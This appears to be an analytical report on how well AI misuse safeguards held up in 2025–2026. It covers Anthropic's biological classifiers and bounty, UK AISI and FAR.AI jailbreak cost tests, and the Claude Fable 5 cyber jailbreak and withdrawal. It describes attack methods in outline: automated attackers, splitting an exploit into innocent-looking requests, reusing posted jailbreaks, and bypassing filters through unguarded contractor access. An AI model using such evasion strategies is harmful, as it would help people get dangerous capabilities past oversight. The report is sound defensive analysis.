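The three Flash models are about equally good attackers, so a forecast based on them would have missed the jump in success with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon's resistance with any of the Flash models would have recorded no successful attacks. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and up to 320 attempts, the success rate rises from 13% to 34%.

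Developers can use strong attackers too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this type. The model finds more successful attacks than human red teamers do. Less than a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that human red teamers still outperformed automated attacks. The model reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6. Few criminals could build such a tool today, so a developer who tests with one has some margin over real attackers, though the margin shrinks as models that anyone can download catch up.

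### Did these attackers have unrealistic advantages?

Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals seldom have a research laboratory's computers and may not know which defence they face. They assumed a large computing budget because they were studying whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. Some of their attacks also had access to the target classifier's confidence scores, which an outsider might not see.

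However, attackers could defeat many of these defences with few resources. In the scenarios where the automated search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The contestants had a text box and could watch the model work. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacker and its target on one consumer graphics card, taking about four minutes per request, although their targets were small models that are easier to break than the best ones.

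Access to the target model is a more serious limit. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks built on small open models did not work on GPT-5. An attacker who could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time, and within four tries in 30% of cases. An attacker who must practise on the real service can be banned at any moment, a risk the laboratory tests did not include.

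Most of the tests were also run with other protections switched off. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it, with the defences outside the model switched on, and a weaker version of their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. This result is a better guide to the risk from a casual attacker than the rates above 90%, but it comes from a single small test. It does not measure how many hours experts need to break a fully protected model.

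In the example safety case's formula, these studies bear on E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards, but not on *a*, the number of attempts to misuse the model. They also don't measure how much harm follows when an attempt succeeds. A near-zero success rate for static attacks gives a developer almost no information about E(r), because nobody in the test was trying to reduce that time.

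## Safeguards against biological misuse, 2025 to 2026

Since May 2025 Anthropic has run safeguards meant to stop people from using its more capable Claude models to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards have been under continuous attack, and Anthropic has published accounts of how they held up. Most of the twelve defences that failed on retest had faced only a fixed list of attacks, but Anthropic pays outsiders to invent new attacks and changes its system when one works. Its record is the strongest evidence in this field that a defender can stay ahead of attackers.

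Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the original argument. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) returns to that argument after the safeguards had been in use for nine months. By then the company could no longer argue that its best models were incapable of helping with biological misuse. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model without its safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Every participant made critical errors, and the 2.5-fold improvement was slightly below the company's 2.8-fold threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway because it was not comfortable ruling out the need for them.

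### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Anthropic expects a non-expert to need weeks or months of help and to ask dozens of questions. A jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model's answers vague or wrong, is of little use to such a person. The company therefore focuses on what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which leave the answers nearly as good as those of a model without safeguards. If these are rare and short-lived, few novices can get enough help to finish, even if many lesser attacks succeed.

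Several measures are meant to keep jailbreaks rare. Besides its classifiers, Anthropic has a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks and contractors who search public forums and the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. It can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a weakness, though a fundamental flaw might take weeks or months to fix.

The 2025 argument also includes a reason to expect few attempts to bypass the classifiers. They block a narrow range of topics, and people with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, so few users have much reason to look for a way around them. This seems right for biological weapons, but it would be a weaker reason for safeguards that interfere with common work, as the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 later did.

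Unlike the imaginary developer in the example safety case, Anthropic doesn't estimate how many people will attempt misuse or how much harm they will do. It wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet ground such numbers in real-world statistics. It instead set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles on them. This avoids guessing the number of attempts, but it also means the conclusion would be the same if that number doubled. Anthropic promised to consider changes in the number of potential attackers but didn't describe a way to count them.

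The argument is weakest if a novice needs only brief help. They might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without using the model again. Anthropic considers this less likely than a long series of questions, but says it is not confident about this and would be less sure of its safeguards if brief help is enough.

### Tests before release

In an early study, 405 invited red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a model guarded by classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

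The jailbreaks also needed further work for each new question. Even after answering seven questions, the successful red teamers spent at least three more hours on the last one. In the example safety case's terms, the time needed to evade the safeguards kept rising with the number of requests. As in that case, the red teamers also received an automatic grade for each answer.

The evidence that jailbreaks make the answers worse is weaker. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained an average of 4.8 of the details that graders looked for, compared with 7.0 for the unguarded model's answers. But Anthropic points out that the red teamers usually moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so nobody knows how much more they could have extracted. On one question, their answers scored higher than the unguarded model's.

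Anthropic released different classifiers from these. They were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, and either difference could make them easier to beat. They stopped 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous version. But that test was static, so it has the same limits that retesting the twelve defences revealed.

Anthropic's test of its patching method has a similar limit. The company split about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming study into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of a set of advanced science questions that was wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took less than an hour, and checking the result took another hour or two.

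The result shows that a patch can stop attacks it was not trained on. However, the people who wrote the later attacks had never encountered the patched classifier, so they could not look for its weaknesses. Based on results like this, Anthropic expected repeated fixes to make the system more robust over time. This is an optimistic version of the assumption that each patch removes a weakness and adds none, but Anthropic stated it openly and hedged it. In the same document, Anthropic predicts that jailbreakers will adapt to classifiers and leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

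### The first nine months

In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would not have been very strong protection. Over 90 days, a novice who can use three answers a day, as in the example safety case, would get 27 answers if a jailbreak worked one day in ten and 54 if it worked one day in five. Either total would cover the dozens of questions that Anthropic thinks a novice needs to ask, though the answers might be of poor quality and might not come when the project required them.

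These classifiers held up much better than predicted. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak against them since their launch. It counts a jailbreak as public if a person could readily find it by searching the internet for a word like "jailbreak". Its contractors had found none in private forums either, though the company says they may simply have failed to get into the right ones.

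The bounty averaged more than 100 active hackers a month, who got free access to a guarded model and tried to extract answers to eight biological questions. Anthropic also runs a special bounty before it makes a significant change to the classifiers. The top payment rose from $26,000 to $45,000. Anthropic had calculated that $26,000 came to $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. At that rate, $45,000 would pay for about 87 hours. The company didn't explain the increase, so the increase doesn't prove that jailbreaks had become harder to find.

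The bounty hunters and outside red teams found some universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent by February, and says that in limited testing most seemed to make the model less capable. It said the fixes took longer than it had hoped, but did not publish how many jailbreaks there were or how long they went unfixed. During that time, the people who reported the jailbreaks knew how to use them, as did anyone else who had found them independently.

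Anthropic's view of private jailbreaks shifted slightly between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it said an attacker was unlikely to find a universal jailbreak alone, because they would have to find it well before the bounty hunters and everyone who posts jailbreaks online. In 2026 it called this plausible, but gave a new reason for reassurance. Many of the jailbreaks it had seen exploited overlapping weaknesses, so it said that fixing one may also close others that nobody had reported. If so, the remaining jailbreaks could become scarcer with each fix even as attackers grow more skilled. The published figures are too few to check this.

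The company concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk of this kind was "very low but not negligible". Given what it knew in February, that was a reasonable judgement about publicly available jailbreaks.

### The monitoring that Anthropic de-emphasised

An offline classifier, which reads traffic afterwards, can be slower and more thorough than one that must decide while the user waits. In 2025 Anthropic planned to use offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks in real use, and said this might let it measure how often people discover them. It also planned to run the classifiers on the bounty hunters' traffic to see how often they detected known jailbreaks. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because it had not found such monitoring actionable enough to prioritise.

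This was the measure most directly relevant to attack pressure. The bounty shows what about a hundred paid hackers a month can do with eight questions, and the searches of forums show what people are willing to publish or sell. Neither shows how many of Claude's ordinary users try to get past the classifiers, how that number is changing or how many succeed. Such a count may do little to help a company fix weaknesses, since most alerts might not reveal anything it can repair, but it would still be useful for a safety case. If attempts tripled in a year while the bounty found the same number of jailbreaks, the developer would know it needed a larger margin.

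McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in which Claude users disguised the purpose of research that could support such weapons. Anthropic blocked their accounts. Some of the cases involved possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. These users may have been quite unlike the novice in Anthropic's argument, who has little training and needs the model's help at every step.

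### How much effort outsiders needed

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards for several companies, so its results do not depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert red teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on most requests for help with biological misuse. On the second, the same task took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required inventing a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

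The Institute attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection, including classifiers like Anthropic's, better safety training and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. Other testers have seen similar improvement. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, says that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards in this area than earlier OpenAI models such as o3.

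Still, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Davies's talk about this work, *State of Jailbreaks*, also reports success against every frontier model, even though the attacks had become much harder. According to UK AISI, the forbidden information its jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as answers from a similar model without safeguards. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that most jailbreaks weaken the model. Skill may explain the difference, since experts who keep refining an attack can recover the lost quality, while a bounty hunter has no reason to continue once the answer passes.

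Seven hours is also short compared with a project that takes months. At the $520 an hour implied by Anthropic's first bounty, seven hours of work would cost about $3,600. A novice could not hire the Institute's staff, but the figure suggests that a small group with some money could afford one expert's help. The delay is useful mainly because few experts want to help such a group, and because a jailbreak that someone shares or sells is likely to reach the developer.

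The 40-fold figure compares only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. The Institute found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and that a model well protected against biological misuse was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. A model's resistance depended mainly on how much work the company had put into its defences.

The Institute was apparently still ahead of Anthropic's other testers in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's next risk report, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes from that report that the Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubts that even the Institute is near the limit of what is possible. Some of this advantage may come from access that criminals lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration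 with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government red teamers the classifiers' scores directly so that they could refine their attacks. But the comparison still means that a hundred bounty hunters a month are a poor stand-in for the best attackers. If they report nothing new, the remaining jailbreaks may simply be too hard for them to find.

### What a jailbreak costs on different models

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured differences between companies by testing four models under identical conditions. The team broke known jailbreaks into their basic elements, built a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

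It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. On Grok, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyber threats alone cost $24. Some of the successful attacks used elements that a person could find online in about 15 minutes.

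The dollar figures measure how long the toolkit has to search, and FAR.AI notes that they are not market prices. They also apply to an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Because the toolkit recombines known techniques, the test is between static and fully adaptive. It gives good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist the attacks in circulation, but much less evidence about how well they would resist a team that spent weeks designing new attacks.

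An attacker who cannot break one model will probably try another, as FAR.AI expects. Anthropic's safeguards can therefore work as intended while the attacker gets the same help elsewhere for $58. A safety case for Claude can still hold, because it only has to show that Claude adds little risk. But if attacks on Claude then fell, it would be wrong to assume the attackers had given up, because they would have moved to other models.

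An unfixed weakness can carry over from one model to the next. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. The attack took about 15 minutes of effort, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

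DeepSeek could add protections to its own service, but anyone can download the model, and the company cannot patch downloaded copies. The best known attack on those copies can only get stronger. A safety case for an open model would have to show either that its safeguards will withstand future attackers as well as those at the time of testing, or that the model is unable to do serious harm.

### Eleven months without classifiers

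While the bounty hunters were attacking the classifiers, about 50,000 people had access to Claude with the classifiers off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. The classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. People with this access generated some 133 million exchanges, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

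The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them could not have screened out even someone with basic skills who wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red teamer.

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of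 the conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones. Staff read only about one in twelve of those, and a malicious contractor with a red-teaming job would have had a ready excuse for asking dangerous questions. Still, probably nobody misused the access, because people who want to make such weapons are rare and an attacker would first have had to learn that the unguarded route existed.

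However, whether anyone took the route matters little to the argument that jailbreaks are rare. The contractors didn't need a jailbreak. An attacker will use the easiest way in, so a measurement of 50 hours or $14,000 on the guarded route is an upper limit on the time or money misuse requires, and the true figure may be far lower. In the invented example from the earlier safety case, the guarded assistant added 0.08 successful attacks a year and an unguarded one added 0.32. If one novice in twenty found an unguarded route, the figure would rise from 0.08 to 0.092. If five in twenty did, it would rise to 0.14, even though the classifiers and every test of them would be unchanged.

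Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, though its February report discusses stolen models, leaked keys and abuse of the exemptions it grants to trusted customers, including up to 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company. The company also sent identical test prompts to its own service and to those run by Amazon and Google, to check that all three blocked the same content. The bounty could not have revealed the gap, because its participants attacked a guarded model through special accounts. More offline monitoring would not have helped much, because the contractors' traffic never reached any system that reviewed it.

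Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. It also said that the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of the same kind exist. That inference is right, and it also applies to other developers, few of whom have published anything comparable. A second incident supports it. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. thezvi concludes from such cases that when someone claims to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance that they bypassed them instead of finding a jailbreak.

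### Better defences or weaker attackers?

Nearly all the evidence that evasion has become harder points to better defences as the cause. The Institute's red teamers did not lose skill in the six months between its two tests, and probably gained some. FAR.AI sent the same attacks to four models at the same time, so the more than hundredfold difference in price cannot come from the attackers. By contrast, an old attack kept working on DeepSeek because nobody had fixed the weakness it exploited.

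Making attacks harder could still persuade some attackers to give up, which would reduce the threat a safety case has to address. Anthropic's narrow classifiers, exemptions and bounty give people reasons to stop looking for jailbreaks or to report the ones they find. But nobody has published a count of attempts against these safeguards over time, so the scarcity of public jailbreaks can't show whether fewer people are trying.

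A developer that has made its model harder to attack must keep working to keep it that way. Suppose, for illustration, that better tools let attackers halve the time they need every six months. If the defence did not change, the seven hours the Institute needed would fall back to ten minutes in less than three years. The defence may also weaken, because developers have reasons to loosen it. Anthropic says that it repeatedly changed its classifiers, partly to make them more robust and partly to make them cheaper, and The Next Web reports that the company relaxed the biological safeguards on one public model in 2026.

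Even a well-maintained defence protects the public only for a limited time. UK AISI observes that the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so more developers can build one each year, and some will protect it badly. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and laboratories can use the delay to prepare, for instance by improving pandemic defences, but the delay ends when an equally capable model appears without such safeguards.

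## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users until July 1. The company's biological safeguards had gone nine months without a publicly known universal jailbreak, but the reported jailbreak concerned cybersecurity, where harmful requests are much harder to tell from harmless ones.

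### The launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had initially considered its Mythos technology too dangerous for general release, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, only to a small group of vetted partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its classifiers flagged a cybersecurity request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

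Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows the abilities the classifiers had to block. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

At launch, Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. That figure is an estimate, and it averages 36 seconds for each of the roughly 100,000 attempts. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, which was protected by safeguards similar to Fable's. They could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single, fairly simple task. In a smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself, none of 2,000 submissions succeeded.

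Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on this when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and said at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

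### From the first claim to the return

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers running. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

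The key report came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

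Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

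### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as making ransomware
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which professional testers also do
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- benign uses, such as debugging

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop everything in the first two groups. To make this more likely, Anthropic set them to also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers gets answers only to requests in this margin, which are of little use to them.

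Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak gets into the margin, or occasionally into ambiguous territory beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

A margin lets attackers get somewhat better at evading the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous, but nobody has measured how much better. The margin's width depends on which requests the classifiers block, and it doesn't translate into hours of an attacker's time.

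A larger margin blocks more harmless requests. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and the new classifier blocks still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe found that Fable 5 balked at bland questions about drug patents and seemed "even touchier" after its return, though this is one user's impression.

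In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that sending 5% of work to Opus is worthwhile because Anthropic would not otherwise have released the model, and all of the work would have gone to Opus. That is a good argument for having a margin, but it doesn't settle how much wider the margin should become each time someone finds a way into it.

### How serious was the breach?

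Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Many, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and a safety case based on uplift would be unaffected. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

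The government's letter gave no details of its concern. The best argument for the government's caution is that officials could not yet know what else the technique could unlock. As the Center for AI Safety points out, the safeguards should have blocked this kind of use. If a simple change of framing got past them within three days, another might have unlocked the abilities that separate Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8.

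Another reason to doubt that the breach was minor is that the Amazon researchers obtained code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's own list places exploit development in the high-risk group, outside the safety margin. The demonstration may have fallen well short of a usable weapon, and weaker models could write it too, but the classifiers still let through something close to what they were meant to stop.

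The order was a poor remedy even if the concern was reasonable. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner, and nobody needed one to use Mythos 5 for cybersecurity work. Steptoe quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, calling the move "simply cartoonish". Ball could not tell whether officials were motivated by hostility to Anthropic or by an extreme view of national security.

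Anthropic has the stronger argument about harm, because Amazon and the government had the same report and could have contradicted Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. But even a harmless breach can be evidence that the classifiers are easier to get past than they appeared in the bounty.

### A thousand hours of testing and a day of public use

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". There is no published figure for how many of them tried to jailbreak it. As a rough estimate, suppose 100 million people had access and one in 100,000 spent an hour a day trying. Together they would spend 1,000 hours a day, matching the hours spent on the entire bounty in the first day. If only one in a million tried, it would take ten days.

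The people putting in these hours differ in skill. The bounty attracted experienced people, while most members of the public would try tricks they had read about. But a release also brings in experts the developer didn't recruit, such as the Amazon researchers, and they can choose targets that the bounty's tasks left out.

The statistics of finding nothing are also weaker than they look. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then

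P(none) = e^(−1000r)

This falls to 5% when r is 0.003, or about one jailbreak per 330 hours. A clean result therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the public put in 1,000 equally skilled hours a day, the result would be compatible with up to three universal jailbreaks a day.

Anthropic later said that its testers had spent thousands of hours in total on the safeguards. With 5,000 hours, the same calculation would still allow one universal jailbreak about every 40 hours of public use. These are upper limits, and the true rate was probably far lower. But a developer would need about 90,000 tester hours without a success to rule out even one expected jailbreak in the first month of release, at the same confidence and with the same estimate of public effort.

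Automated testing can supply some of that volume. In one internal Anthropic test, an attacking model had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short hacking task, and it could rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers stopped it. The attacker succeeded on 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5, which is a large improvement. But the attacker was a version of Opus 4.7, and a stronger one might do much better, as Gemini 4 Argon did against its targets.

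### The next technique

The 99% figure for the new classifier measures protection against one technique that Anthropic already knew about. Like any static result, it is weak evidence about new attacks. A more useful test would be to give the Amazon researchers the new version and record how long they take to find another jailbreak.

CAISI's opinion doesn't fill this gap, because CAISI praised the old safeguards as well as the new ones. We also can't infer much from the repair time about how fast Anthropic can patch. The order was lifted after eighteen days, but that time included negotiations with the government, and the model was offline throughout, whereas in the example safety case the model stays in use during the grace period.

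There is some evidence that fixes accumulate. The security company 0DIN keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and tries them on new models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut short the tests on Fable 5, so 0DIN expected the last number to rise, but many old techniques had still stopped working. The catalogue cannot include techniques that nobody has yet reported, so a developer who counted only the known ones would see attackers appear to run out of options even if they were finding new ones.

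The Amazon technique was also awkward to block. Defenders ask AI models to find and fix flaws in code every day, so a classifier that stops the technique will also stop some of those requests. If attackers keep finding requests that look like ordinary work, the developer must either keep widening the margin or accept some small breaches. Neither option requires attackers to get weaker, but widening the margin blocks more legitimate work with every patch.

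### A severity scale with a moving baseline

During the dispute, developers and the government had no shared way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

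| Measure | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | One narrow target | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak it describes would get CJS-0.

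Capability gain depends on what else attackers have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would get a serious rating, assuming no other tool could find it then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would get zero.

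This is reasonable for judging one model's uplift, but it means scores can fall because attackers have become stronger. Suppose a jailbreak lets a model find a class of flaws that nothing else can find, and a year later a free model finds them without any jailbreak. The jailbreak's score drops to zero, even though more people can now find the flaws. So a developer can't conclude that attack pressure is falling just because its jailbreaks score lower every year.

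A score can also rise while the model stays the same. A secret technique scores zero for discoverability, then gets the maximum once someone posts it online. A CJS level is valid only for the date of its assessment, so a safety case that relies on one needs a plan to rescore it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the shared scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have reason to understate their severity. They propose an independent body that would receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and says that companies dispute the severity of its findings even though it has contacts with them. An outside grader would be especially useful for scoring capability gain, because a zero there ends the assessment.

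They also credit Anthropic with opening a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no secrecy agreement. The channel doesn't pay, so it may not attract someone who could sell a jailbreak, but it gives other researchers a reason to report what they find.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. The system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Ferreira compares the system to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws.

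### Fable 5.1 and what still counts as a jailbreak

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This claim is narrower than reporting no universal jailbreak. In the company's example, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not count as critical.

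FAR.AI's July tests of Fable 5 suggest that the safeguards are strong, and so do other results. On Fable 5.1, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information for only two of 200 harmful or ambiguous queries.

In the most informative test, Trajectory Labs staff attacked Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never told the model the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the missing parts.

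Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. But a classifier trained on the Amazon technique offers no protection against this approach, because Anthropic's policy allows each separate request. To stop it, a developer would have to recognise the purpose behind requests that attackers can spread over many conversations and more than one company's models.

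Fable 5.1 also lets everyone search source code for flaws, which Anthropic considers mainly useful to defenders. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to work without the source. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, although the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable.

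Most of what the Amazon researchers did in June would therefore probably no longer count as a jailbreak. The change supports Anthropic's view that the breach did little harm, and defenders will face fewer needless refusals. It also makes jailbreak counts hard to compare over time, because the number can fall when a developer permits something it used to block, even if attackers are as numerous and skilled as before.

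## What malicious users of AI models do when they are blocked

Jailbreak counts describe the safeguards more than the attackers, but developers also publish records of users they caught. Some of these records follow what the users did after losing their accounts. Many came back under new names, used someone else's account or moved to a model with weaker safeguards. Few are known to have stopped, though a developer would rarely find out if they had.

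### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify the user's actions under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what cyberattackers do. The paper gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because the score is a sum, someone who builds working malware can score high even without a known victim.

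Most of these 832 people used Claude to prepare attacks. Two thirds had it help with malware, and 84% wanted help avoiding detection. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into.

Malicious activity shifted slightly over the year, from preparation towards work inside networks. Between the first and second six months, building attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose much more, from 33.5% to 56.1%.

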